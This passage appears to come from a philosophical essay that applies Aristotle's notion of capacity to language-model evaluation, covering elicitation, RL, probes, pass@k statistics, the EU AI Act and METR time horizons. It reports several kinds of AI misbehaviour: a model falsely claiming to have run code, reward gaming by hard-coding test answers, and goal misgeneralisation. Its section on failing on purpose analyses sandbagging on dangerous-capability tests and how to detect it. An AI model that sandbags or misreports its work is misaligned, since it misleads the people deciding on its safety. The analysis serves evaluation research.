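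Two checks show that this is more than a new name for fast and slow learning. When researchers shuffled the training answers at random, the EDL fell to nearly zero, so it doesn't simply measure the amount of training. When they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, the information it later needed for the target task fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, because the earlier teaching had turned a case of learning into one of elicitation. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a related result for parameters instead of examples. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training a few thousand to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it.

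The measure depends on the training method, covers only training on correct answers and not reinforcement learning, and can make a model that is only learning the answer format look as if it is acquiring a skill. There is also no number of bits at which revealing ends and teaching begins. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) studied models learning the identifiers that a medical database assigns to human traits and symptoms. The facts a model learned fastest were mostly those it already had some trace of, though too faint to appear reliably in its answers, so fine-tuning on them both reveals and teaches. Aristotle's pupil must also pass through a stage of knowing some grammar, and Aristotle doesn't say in *On the Soul* in which sense the pupil is then a knower.

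### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Researchers disagree most about long training. Developers have improved models' reasoning with reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics with known answers. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this mostly makes a model succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. The trained models' reasoning was already among the base models' outputs, and the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, did add new patterns of reasoning. The conclusion concerned only the six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared.

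The mathematics shows how a dramatic improvement can come from making an existing success more frequent. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, consider training that rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. If *p*₀(*y*) is the original probability of an answer *y* and *R*(*y*) is its reward, the best new distribution is

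*q*(*y*) = *p*₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*) / *β*) / *Z*,

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a correct answer has a probability of 0.1 per cent and earns a reward of 1, while every other answer earns 0. With *β* at 0.5, the correct answer rises only to about 0.7 per cent. With *β* at 0.1, it rises to about 96 per cent. A user would see a model that had gone from hopeless to reliable, though training had only multiplied a probability that was there before. An answer whose original probability was zero would stay at zero.

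But a language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero, so on this reasoning training could never create anything. Li and Liu therefore ask which behaviours a model can reach within a limited budget for sampling and search. Training elicits a behaviour if it makes an already reachable behaviour more frequent, and creates one if it makes an unreachable behaviour reachable. This is a sensible fix, but it makes the answer depend on the budget. The same training run might create a skill for someone with a budget of 100 attempts and elicit it for someone with a budget of a million.

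Several replies to Yue and colleagues found that some problems became solvable through training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this happens with training on a planned sequence of problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked whether a model solved each problem at least once in 256 attempts as training progressed. The model began to solve some problems it had never solved, but as training continued it increasingly stopped solving others. Training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts left the model able to solve more problems within 256 attempts than the base model, whereas training on problems it already solved more often could reduce the number it solved.

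A model may be able to solve a problem even if it fails 256 times. If its success rate is 1 in 1,000, there is a 77 per cent chance that all 256 attempts fail. Going from no successes in 256 attempts to at least one is therefore evidence of a large change in what the model does in practice, but not evidence that it gained an ability it completely lacked before.

According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), an improvement in first-attempt accuracy can hide that a model no longer solves problems the base model could solve with repeated tries. Someone who compared only first attempts would think the model had gained a strong capacity and would not notice that it had lost some weak ones.

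Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, conclude that the model they studied had the knowledge from the start of training. Its first-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent over training, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They also trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning errors from the model's internal activity, and these did about equally well at all 13 stages of training that they examined. The initial 94.5 per cent supports their conclusion for most of the problems, but the 2.4-point rise fits at least as well with the view that training made the model able to solve a few problems it could not solve before.

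*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* offers a way to reconcile the findings. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so a model that gets each of 100 independent steps right 90 per cent of the time completes the solution about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 99 per cent, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time. The training adds no new steps, but the model can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before.

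In that case, training seems to have created the capacity to solve the problem, even though it only strengthened the capacity for each step, because being fairly good at each step may not be enough to complete the whole solution. The base model is to the long solution somewhat as earth is to the statue, since it had to change first and a request was not enough to change it. This can be true even if the solution had some probability above zero before training. Yue and colleagues are still right about a great many cases, in which the model could already produce a correct solution within a few dozen attempts and training made it the usual one.

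### Elicitation without an answer key

If a tester gives a model no correct answers, an improvement can't come from answers the tester supplied. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, therefore trained models on labels the models had produced themselves. Their method looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no labels contradict one another. It starts with about eight examples labelled at random, adds or revises one label at a time, and usually keeps a change if it makes the whole set fit together better. The researchers then fine-tune the model on these labels.

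Models trained this way did as well as models trained on the correct labels at judging whether claims were true and whether mathematical solutions were correct. Before this training, they had often done no better than chance, even with a highly optimised prompt. The researchers also gave models pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was by the man. The method reached 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for human annotators. The tester supplied a description of the task and a rule of consistency, such as that two different answers can't both be right. Neither contains information about how men and women write, so the model must have learned that in its earlier training.

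The method fails when the labels follow a preference the model couldn't have learned. Wen and colleagues made pairs of poems, labeled the one containing the word "sun" as better, and asked the model only which poem was better. The model did no better than guessing. They expected this, since a poem's quality doesn't depend on that word.

The model could presumably have sorted the poems, since any model that can read them can find the word "sun", but it lacked information about what the tester wanted. One sentence of instruction would have supplied this. Training on a few labelled pairs would have done so too, and would have raised the model's score sharply without teaching it to recognise the word. Some of what looks like teaching in an elicitation experiment is only the tester explaining the task.

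### Is a decodable state a capacity?

Researchers can also look for a skill without getting the model to show it. They record the model's internal activity as it reads a prompt and train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict some fact from that activity. In October 2026, *Structured but Silent*, by Choo, Song and colleagues, used probes to test whether models represent what a request requires. The paper sorted requests by whether the answer needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or reasoning, and whether carrying out the request changes something in the world, as booking a flight does.

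After training on 1,600 labelled requests, the probes for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right for 94 per cent of 920 new requests. When the researchers gave the same model the definitions and four examples and asked it to state the labels, it got all three right for 68 per cent. For 29.6 per cent of the requests, the probes were right and the stated answer was wrong, and the reverse happened for 3.6 per cent. Three other models showed a similar gap.

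The probes were right in 94 per cent of cases and the model in 68. This gap doesn't establish that the model knew answers it failed to give, because much of the probes' success could come from learning to sort information in the wording of the requests. The probes had 400 times as many labelled examples as the model had in its prompt, and some of the labels follow conventions that need learning. "Find a hotel", for instance, counts as a request that changes nothing, even if the user obviously means to book one. Classifiers that saw only the text of the requests, and not the model's internal activity, scored between 83 and 86 per cent.

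The researchers tested this with 220 misleadingly worded requests, such as a question about a report called "Current Stock" that already gave the stock figure. The Llama probes fell to 60 per cent, but the text-only classifiers fell further, to between 36 and 39 per cent. So the internal activity contains information that those classifiers missed. The researchers did not test whether the model uses this information when choosing or running a tool.

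For Aristotle that would decide the matter, because a capacity is a source of change and helps to explain what its owner does. A grammar book contains more grammar than most people know, and a reader can extract it, but the book doesn't know grammar. A state that only an outside classifier can read is like the book. By the standard of Theta 7, the model can't do anything with that state until the classifier is added. If researchers altered the state and the model then chose a different tool, they would have evidence that the state belongs to a capacity. Until then, the 94 per cent shows only that the materials for an answer are present, which doesn't establish that the model could give it.

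A model's own probabilities are better evidence, because it generates text from them. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested models on pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one inflection, which makes one of them ungrammatical. Averaged over the largest base model in each of six families, the models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability 82 per cent of the time. When asked outright which sentence was correct, they chose the grammatical one 70 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B chose it only 55 per cent of the time, little better than guessing, although it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in 81 per cent of pairs.

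Many people speak their own language correctly but can't explain its rules, and these models seem to be similar. They have a capacity to favour grammatical sentences and a poorer one to judge them when asked. But after further training to follow instructions, the largest Gemma 4 model scored higher when asked outright (82 per cent) than when measured by its probabilities (76 per cent). Each measurement is evidence about a somewhat different skill, rather than a direct measure of what the model "really" knows.

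### An experiment to separate revealing from teaching

The best test would use models whose history the tester controls and score them on things the training examples could not have taught. The invented functions used to study password locks suit this test. Suppose 32 unrelated functions each turn four digits into four others. One model learns all 32, then learns to return the digits unchanged for 16 of them unless it sees a password. A second model never learns those 16. A third sees some examples of each of the 16, but too few to apply them reliably. All three fail on the 16 functions by default, so their default scores don't distinguish them.

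The tester now trains each model on correct examples of eight of the missing functions and scores it on the other eight. The functions are unrelated, so examples of some contain no information about the others. If a model improves on the eight left out, the training has revealed a capacity, but if it improves only on the eight it practised, the training has taught it those functions. If several half-taught models were tested, and those with more earlier practice recovered more of the functions left out, then the difference between revealing and teaching would be one of degree, and a yes-or-no answer would be wrong for the models in between.

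The experiment needs a control for training that only disturbs the lock. Greenblatt and colleagues found that even training a locked model on the weak model's own answers slightly improved its performance on two of four tasks. The tester should therefore give copies of each model the same amount of training with shuffled answers, and count only the improvement beyond what those copies show.

A different comparison is needed when a model's history is unknown. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained only a small, random share of the parameters available for fine-tuning. They compared the effect on a suspected behaviour with the effect on behaviours the model was not thought to have. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, though ordinary test prompts show no sign of this. Training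 5 per cent of the parameters on examples of such claims produced 64 per cent of the effect of training them all. For two control behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the figure was zero. The difference disappeared when too many parameters were trained, and the model learned nothing when there were too few.

Kane and colleagues studied what models tend to do, not what they can do, and have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit. A tester applying it to skills would need control tasks that are equally hard to learn from scratch. Otherwise, a new skill that is easy to learn could be mistaken for a hidden existing one. Real skills also overlap more than invented functions do. A few solved chemistry problems may teach a way of reasoning that helps with other chemistry, so improvement on problems outside the examples would be weaker evidence of an existing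 capacity than it is for the eight untrained functions. Giving the same examples to a second model of similar general ability, trained without the chemistry, would show how much of the improvement the examples can produce by themselves.

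## Whose purpose decides what counts as doing well?

Every test of a capacity needs a standard of success, which someone has to choose. When the model in Wen and colleagues' poem experiment chose wrongly, it was wrong only by a standard it had no way of knowing. Aristotle's strong sense also needs a standard, since a person speaks "well" by some measure of good speech, and "as intended" only if someone intends something. If that standard had to come from one overall purpose, or *telos*, the strong sense would be hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which people use for tasks as different as preparing tax returns and writing bedtime stories.

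### One purpose or many?

Aristotle's account in Delta 12 requires no overall purpose. His examples are walking, speaking and the sound of a lyre, and each has its own standard. Someone can complain that a man cannot speak, meaning that he cannot speak clearly, without having a view about what human beings are for.

The idea that human beings have one characteristic function comes from the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle starts with people who practise a craft. A lyre-player's function is to play the lyre, and a good lyre-player's is to play it well. He then asks whether a carpenter and a tanner can have functions while a human being has none, and points out that eyes, hands and feet have them. To find the human function, he looks for what is peculiar to humans. He rules out growth, which plants share, and perception, which horses and oxen share. That leaves an active life guided by reason,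 so the human good is to carry on that activity well over a complete life.

The weak point in Aristotle's argument is the step from craftsmen and organs to human beings. A carpenter has a function because he took up carpentry, and an eye has one because of what it does for the body, but neither fact shows that a human being as such has a function. The same step would be weak for a model. One set of weights may run a programming tool, a translation service and a customer-service desk. It doesn't follow from each application having a function that the weights have a single function of their own.

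De Haas (2018), in *Potentiality in Aristotle's psychology and ethics*, notes that the *Protrepticus* treats a human being as having several powers. Aristotle therefore needs a further argument to identify the proper function, which he decides is the exercise of the best power, thinking. There is no agreed ranking of a model's powers that would allow a similar choice.

The strong sense of capacity doesn't require an overall purpose. The *Ethics* begins with different ends for different arts: health for medicine, a ship for shipbuilding, victory for strategy. Aristotle also doubts that knowing some universal good would make a weaver or a carpenter better at his own work. Similarly, we can ask whether a model translates contracts well without first deciding what would make it a good model.

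### Judging an artefact from outside

A lyre has no intentions, so the standard for its tone must come from somewhere else. In the *Physics*, Aristotle distinguishes natural things, which have a source of movement and rest in themselves, from products of art, which do not. A bed may rot because it is wood, but not because it is a bed. He repeats the sophist Antiphon's example that if someone planted a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood, not a bed. The source of the bed's production is outside it, in the carpenter.

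This passage concerns what produces and moves an artefact. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, extends the discussion to what an artefact is for. Nothing in the wood makes a bed something to sleep on. Makers impose that purpose and users sustain it, and Fourie thinks people impose purposes on AI systems too, through design, training and deployment.

Fourie uses Aristotle's notion of hypothetical necessity to explain how an imposed purpose can still create firm requirements. If people are to sleep on something, it must be stable, roughly level and a suitable height. Once musicians want a lyre to accompany singers, a lyre that doesn't stay in tune is a bad one, whatever its owner thinks of it.

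Makers and users can disagree, and Aristotle gives priority to the users' art. He ranks the ends of riding above those of bridle-making because bridle-making serves riding, which in turn serves strategy. A bridle with beautiful stitching is still bad if riders can't control a horse with it. In a definition that de Haas quotes from the *Eudemian Ethics*, virtue belongs to anything that has "a certain use or work", which also leaves room for users.

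Modern philosophers disagree about where an artefact's function comes from. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) lists accounts that base it on designers' intentions, users' practices and goals, the artefact's role in a larger system, or its history of selection and use. Ferrario sorts AI systems by their "techno-function", the technical capability their designers intended, such as predicting credit risk from financial data. But whether a system works correctly also depends on where people use it. Intensive-care doctors need a medical system to explain its predictions, but people rarely need that from a spam filter.

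*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) likewise holds that two artefacts with the same techno-function may differ in identity if they operate in settings with different expectations. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) discusses the legal philosopher Ehrenberg's distinction between the function a designer gives an artefact and the function it has in use, and notes that the function in use can in time become the artefact's proper function.

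A techno-function is less helpful for a general-purpose model. Ferrario rejects labels as broad as "predictor" because they would put medical software and military targeting in the same kind. Yet any description that covers everything people do with a language model will be about as broad as "generating text". Ferrario's theory is about complete AI systems, in which the trained model is only one part, and a complete system's purpose is easier to state.

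### Predicting text and earning reward

If an artefact's history fixes its function, the obvious candidate for a language model's function is predicting text, which makes up most of its training. Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a history of learning or selection can give a thing standards of success, as natural selection does for a heart. A glacier has no such history, so nothing it does counts as succeeding or failing.

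Predicting text well can conflict with doing what a user asks. Suppose a user asks a question that people often get wrong, and 60 per cent of the answers in the model's training text make the same mistake while 40 per cent are right. When the text contains an answer to which the model gave probability *p*, the training loss is −log₂ *p* bits. A model that gives the mistake a probability of 60 per cent and the right answer 40 per cent has an average loss of about 0.97 bits. A model that gives the mistake 1 per cent and the right answer 99 per cent has an average loss of about 3.99 bits. The second model is far more useful to the user but much worse at predicting the text.

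*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that people who dismiss language models as mere text predictors confuse the training objective with the mechanism that achieves it. The best way to predict text may be to build an internal model of how the world works. The historical account is about standards, not mechanisms, so this argument doesn't refute it. But the argument suggests why prediction is a poor standard for a finished model, since learning to predict can give a model skills in arithmetic or translation, which have their own standards.

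The reward used in later training is a stronger candidate, because the developer chooses it to encourage useful behaviour and this training does much to turn a text predictor into an assistant. But the reward may measure the right thing over too narrow a range, which Fourie lists as a kind of reward misspecification. Suppose a developer rewards programs that pass ten tests, and a user asks for a program that can sort any list. A program that only stores the ten expected answers gets the full reward but can't sort a new list. We can call this reward misspecified only because it fails to capture what someone wanted, which is a standard separate from the reward.

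### Developers, companies and users

Some developers publish a statement of how their models should behave. The best argument for judging a model by this statement is that it records the maker's considered choice, which is close to what Aristotle calls *prohairesis*. Outsiders can also compare the statement with what the model does, whereas they rarely see the reward used in training.

The user's request could set the standard because it specifies which activity the model is supposed to do well. Aristotle observes that a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, but takes that end for granted and works out the means. A request gives a model an end in much the same way.

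Suppose a user asks for a glowing review of a restaurant he has never visited, and under the developer's statement the model should not help people deceive others. A model that declines does what the developer intended but fails the user, while one that writes a persuasive review serves the user against the developer's intention. But refusing doesn't show how well the model writes reviews, so the statement is a better guide to which skills a model should use than to what counts as having them. Aristotle similarly has politics decide which sciences a state should study and who should learn them, which doesn't imply that politicians decide which proofs in geometry are sound.

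Often more than two parties are involved. Fourie points out that the purposes of training, of deployment, of an institution and of its users may conflict or only partly overlap. An airline may instruct its booking agent to refuse refunds after 30 days, and a customer may ask for one on day 40. She may ask for a refund when she really wants to reach a wedding on time, which a free change of flight would achieve. An evaluator marking the agent's reply has to decide whether to judge it by the airline's rule, the customer's request or the customer's aim.

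### Could a model have aims of its own?

The speaker in Delta 12 falls short of his own intention, so the closest match to "as intended" would be a model's own aims, if it has any. *Against Coercion* treats whether a model has aims as a harder question than whether it understands concepts. Fourie holds that an AI system has no end by nature, however complex its internal workings, because people impose its ends from outside. Butlin thinks some systems do have goals, depending on how they learned.

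Butlin compares AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games. AlexNet's training supplied the correct label for every picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. DQN received only the game score, and its moves changed what it saw next, so it had to learn which moves led to points later. DQN keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the total reward that will follow from each action. After acting, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

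*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the immediate reward, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the old estimate for the action it took, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the action earns no points, and the best next action has an estimate of 10. With *γ* at 0.9, the result is 0 + 9 − 2 = 7, so the estimate rises although the action itself earned nothing. DQN comes to choose the action for what it leads to, and Butlin takes this kind of behaviour to be what makes a system an agent. AlexNet, like a heart, has a function but no goal.

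By this test, learning to predict existing text gives a language model a function without a goal, because the right answer is already in the text and the model's guess doesn't change what follows. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, where each step changes the next situation, might give it goals, but not necessarily the ones the developer intended. Fourie cites research on systems that kept their skills while pursuing something other than the reward. For example, an agent trained in mazes with a green door beside every exit might learn to head for green doors. In a new maze where the green door is far from the exit, it may take the shortest route to the door, succeeding by its own aim but earning no reward.

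### Purpose and competence in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider specifies this purpose in its instructions, technical documentation, and promotional and sales materials, so an advertisement could widen it. This definition of performance is close to Aristotle's "as intended", but it refers to the provider's intention instead of the speaker's.

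The Act defines a general-purpose AI model without reference to an intended purpose. Such a model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", however it reaches the market. "Competently" resembles Aristotle's "well", applied task by task, although the definition doesn't specify who judges competence. The Act does mention purposes when it defines a general-purpose AI *system*, which uses such a model and can serve a variety of purposes. It thus attributes competence to the model and intended purpose to the system, much as Ferrario treats the model as one part of a system with a function. A provider could still describe an assistant's purpose so broadly that a buyer would learn very little from its "performance".

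The Act also covers uses that a provider doesn't intend but could reasonably foresee. In July 2026 an amending regulation left these definitions unchanged but added a ban based on both purpose and capability. The ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent (Council of the EU, 2026). A provider may not market a system intended to generate this material. Whatever purpose the provider states, the ban also applies if the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design, training or capabilities make such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification. For users, the ban depends on whether they use the system for the purpose of generating such material.

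### Skills the developer wants left unused

The difference between doing a task well and acting as intended is clearest in tests of dangerous skills. A developer may train a model never to help anyone break into a network, while an evaluator tests how well it can. If the model breaks in quickly and without detection during the test, it does the task well and does what the evaluator wanted but the developer didn't. Whether it acted as intended therefore depends on whose intention we mean, though the developer and the evaluator can agree on what counts as a successful break-in.

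A doctor can use medicine to cure or to harm because, as Aristotle explains in Theta, a single account covers both a thing and its absence. Someone who understands what keeps a heart beating also understands what would stop it. Likewise, knowing how to find a network's weak points helps someone repair them or attack through them.

In the *Ethics*, Aristotle contrasts such knowledge with states of character, which don't produce contrary results. A just person, for example, is disposed to act justly. A developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is trying to give it something like a state of character, but the model can still have the knowledge it would need to fulfill them.

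But Aristotle doesn't treat health and disease equally. Medicine concerns health by its own nature and disease only accidentally, because disease is the removal of health. A poisoner therefore uses medical knowledge without achieving the purpose of medicine. This isn't a problem for the evaluator, because she wants to know how well the model could help poison someone, not whether it would make a good doctor.

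Aristotle provides a way to describe that case in the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A clever bad man can calculate correctly and reach the goal he set himself, although what he gets is "a great evil". Aristotle won't call this excellence in deliberation, because excellence in deliberation tends towards what is good. But he distinguishes succeeding in relation to a particular end from succeeding in relation to the end without qualification, and an evaluation of a dangerous skill needs only a particular end.

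These passages show how a skill can have its own standard even when nobody should use it, so the comparison still holds for "well". They don't settle whose intention should count in "as intended", and the idea of a skill for opposites doesn't fit every danger. A break-in removes security roughly as disease removes health, but a nerve agent is not the absence of anything. An evaluator also can't assume that a model with one side of a skill has the other. A model that reliably finds flaws in code may be unable to exploit them, so she has to test both abilities.

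### Failing on purpose

Aristotle also writes that in an art "he who errs willingly is preferable". A pianist who plays a wrong note as a joke is better at the piano than one who can't find the right note. Similarly, a model that could pass a test of a dangerous skill but deliberately fails it is better at the task than one that fails because it lacks the skill.

It is hard to establish that a failure was willing. A beginner who wants to miss a target will miss it too, so failing on purpose doesn't prove skill. The evaluator needs a kind of failure that an ignorant model would be unlikely to produce. On 20 questions with four options each, a model that guessed would get every answer wrong only about 0.3 per cent of the time (0.75²⁰). A score of zero therefore suggests that the model recognised the right answers and avoided them, unless a consistent misunderstanding misled it. But a model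 that deliberately got five questions right would score the same as a typical guesser.

Aristotle reverses the ranking for practical wisdom and the virtues, where the person who errs willingly is worse. Suppose two models are equally good at breaking into networks. One tells the evaluator that it won't attempt the attack, while the other pretends to try but fails on purpose. Both leave the skill unused, as the developer wanted, but the model that pretends also misleads the people who must decide whether it is safe to release. To judge it worse, we need a standard for conduct, such as the developer's published statement, as well as a standard for breaking into networks.

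## Can success rates do the work of the two senses?

Once a tester has decided what counts as success, she can measure how often a model succeeds. That rate may seem to make the distinction between weak and strong capacity unnecessary. If the model succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, a user who knows that rate knows what to expect, and "weak capacity" seems to describe the same fact less precisely. Researchers also have two standard statistics, pass@k and pass^k, that resemble exact versions of Aristotle's two senses.

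### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose a model passes a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and no attempt affects any other. It fails one attempt with probability 1 − *p*, and fails *k* attempts in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ,

and the probability that all of them succeed is

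pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

For a single attempt, the chance of succeeding at least once and the chance of succeeding every time both equal *p*, but they soon diverge as the number of attempts grows. A model that succeeds 90 per cent of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts, but has only a 35 per cent chance of succeeding in all ten.

A model that passes one attempt in 20 has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent, chance of passing at least once in 100 independent attempts (*k* = 100). This helps only a user who can tell which attempt succeeded. On average, the hundred attempts contain 5 successes and 95 failures, so a user who picks one at random still has only a 5 per cent chance of picking a success. Even a checker that accepts every right answer and only 5 per cent of the wrong ones will accept about 5 right answers and 4.75 wrong ones, so nearly half of what it accepts will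 be wrong.

The tester doesn't know *p* and has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of attempts. Suppose she makes *n* attempts and *c* of them succeed. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* of the attempts, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those choices contain only failures. Her estimate of pass@k is the share of choices that contain at least one success:

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

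With one success in 20 attempts and *k* = 10, the estimate is 50 per cent, because a random half of the attempts has an even chance of including the success. The matching estimate of pass^k is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, credit the pass@k estimator to Chen and colleagues and the pass^k estimator to Yao and colleagues. Both estimators are right on average over many repetitions of the experiment. Putting the observed 5 per cent into the original formula would give 40 per cent. This shortcut tends to make pass@k too low and pass^k too high.

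The estimates also assume that the order of the attempts doesn't matter. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, this holds when each attempt leaves everything outside the model unchanged for the next. If an agent deletes a customer's booking on its first attempt, its second attempt is at a different task.

### Two models that average 50 per cent

Suppose two models each pass half of their attempts on a large set of tasks. One, the erratic model, passes each task on half of its attempts. The other, the steady model, always passes half of the tasks and never passes the rest.

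| | Average | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic model | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Steady model | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On any task, the erratic model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing all ten attempts and the same chance of passing all ten. The steady model gets the same result on a task every time. To get these figures, a tester must calculate pass@10 and pass^10 for each task and then average them. If she put the overall 50 per cent success rate into the formulas, both models would look erratic.

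The average leaves out how the success rate varies from task to task. The steady model has a dependable capacity for half of the tasks and, as far as the attempts show, no capacity for the others. The erratic model has some capacity for all of them but a dependable capacity for none. A programmer with good tests would prefer the erratic model, since it will solve almost any of the tasks within ten attempts. An employer who knew which tasks the steady model passes would prefer the steady model.

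*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this contrast between two real models. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and a consultancy's IT and HR support. A program plays the customer or employee, and the model has to ask for missing information, follow the company's rules and change the right records. Each model attempted each task 20 times, with the records restored before every attempt.

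| | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 58.3% | 57.4% |
| pass@20 | 71.0% | 93.9% |
| pass^20 | 46.9% | 17.6% |
| Tasks passed 20 times out of 20 | 231 | 68 |
| Tasks never passed | 147 | 31 |
| Average on retail tasks | 71.7% | 82.2% |
| Average on the bank's IT tasks | 60.9% | 41.4% |

The averages for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3, a model with openly available weights, are too close for the test to separate the two. But GPT-6 Astra got the same result every time on about three-quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on about a fifth. The pass^20 figures are slightly too high, because Li and colleagues calculated them by raising each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. They preferred this to the unbiased estimate, which is zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes and so leaves little to distinguish models on hard tasks. With their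 method, a task passed 19 times out of 20 contributes 36 per cent instead of nothing. With the unbiased estimate, GPT-6 Astra's figure is 46 per cent and Kimi-K3's is 13 per cent.

### How often and how well

Some researchers already use these statistics to separate what a model can do from what it does reliably. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests programming agents, treats pass@3 as a sign of capability and pass^3 as a sign of reliability, and reports that scores fall by a factor of two to three from the first to the second. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calls pass@k an optimistic bound on a model's capabilities and pass^k a pessimistic one. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes pass@k as a direct test of whether any of a model's possible outputs contains correct reasoning. But it uses only eight attempts, and a model that succeeds one time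 in 20 will fail all eight about two-thirds of the time.

Using pass@k to measure the weak capacity and pass^k to measure the strong one requires choosing a value of *k*, and there is no mathematical basis for that choice. As *k* grows, pass@k approaches 100 per cent even for UNIFORM, which produces random tokens, while pass^k approaches zero for any model that ever fails. An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time has almost no chance of passing 1,000 attempts in a row.

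More fundamentally, both statistics describe how often a model meets the same standard, whereas Aristotle's two senses differ in the standard itself. The man who stammers through his toasts may have a pass^k of 100 per cent if success means that the guests can make out his words, but a pass@k of zero if it means speaking fluently. A brilliant pianist who walks off stage on four nights out of five, by contrast, has a low success rate by a very high standard.

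Success rates can still express the distinction if the tester uses two criteria. Suppose a model writes 100 business letters, of which 96 are understandable and 30 are good enough to send. Every letter that is good enough to send is also understandable, so the stricter rate can't exceed the more lenient one:

*r*(strict) ≤ *r*(lenient).

This is the percentage version of Aristotle's rule that whoever does a thing well also does it. The tester obtained it by deciding beforehand what makes a letter understandable and what makes it fit to send. She could not have worked out the difference between those two standards from either rate alone.

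The choice of criterion can greatly change the results. Li and colleagues passed an attempt only if it left the company's records exactly right. In a separate analysis of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, they found that in 67 per cent the agent had finished cleanly, changed something in the records and received no error message from its last tool call. An evaluator who relied on those signs would have counted these failures as successes.

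### Time horizons and their thresholds

METR, the evaluation group, expresses success rates in terms of task length, which outsiders can picture. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task at which a fitted curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length here means the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes.

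METR first pays skilled people to do each task and takes an average of their successful times, or uses an expert's estimate where it has no reliable times. It then runs the model six times on each task. Finally it fits a curve that relates the model's probability of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

A higher *α* means the model succeeds more often at every task length, and a higher *β* means its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = *α*/*β*. At *p* = 0.8 the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, so log₂ *t* = (*α* − 1.39)/*β*. The 80 per cent horizon is therefore shorter than the 50 per cent horizon by a factor of 2 to the power 1.39/*β*.

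Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the following figures from METR's data file in October 2026. They are METR's latest pairs of horizons, though newer models have since come out.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |

Whether Mythos Preview could do half a day's work therefore depends on the success rate required. It could at 50 per cent but not at 80 per cent. If the curve held at higher rates, the model's 99 per cent horizon would be about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

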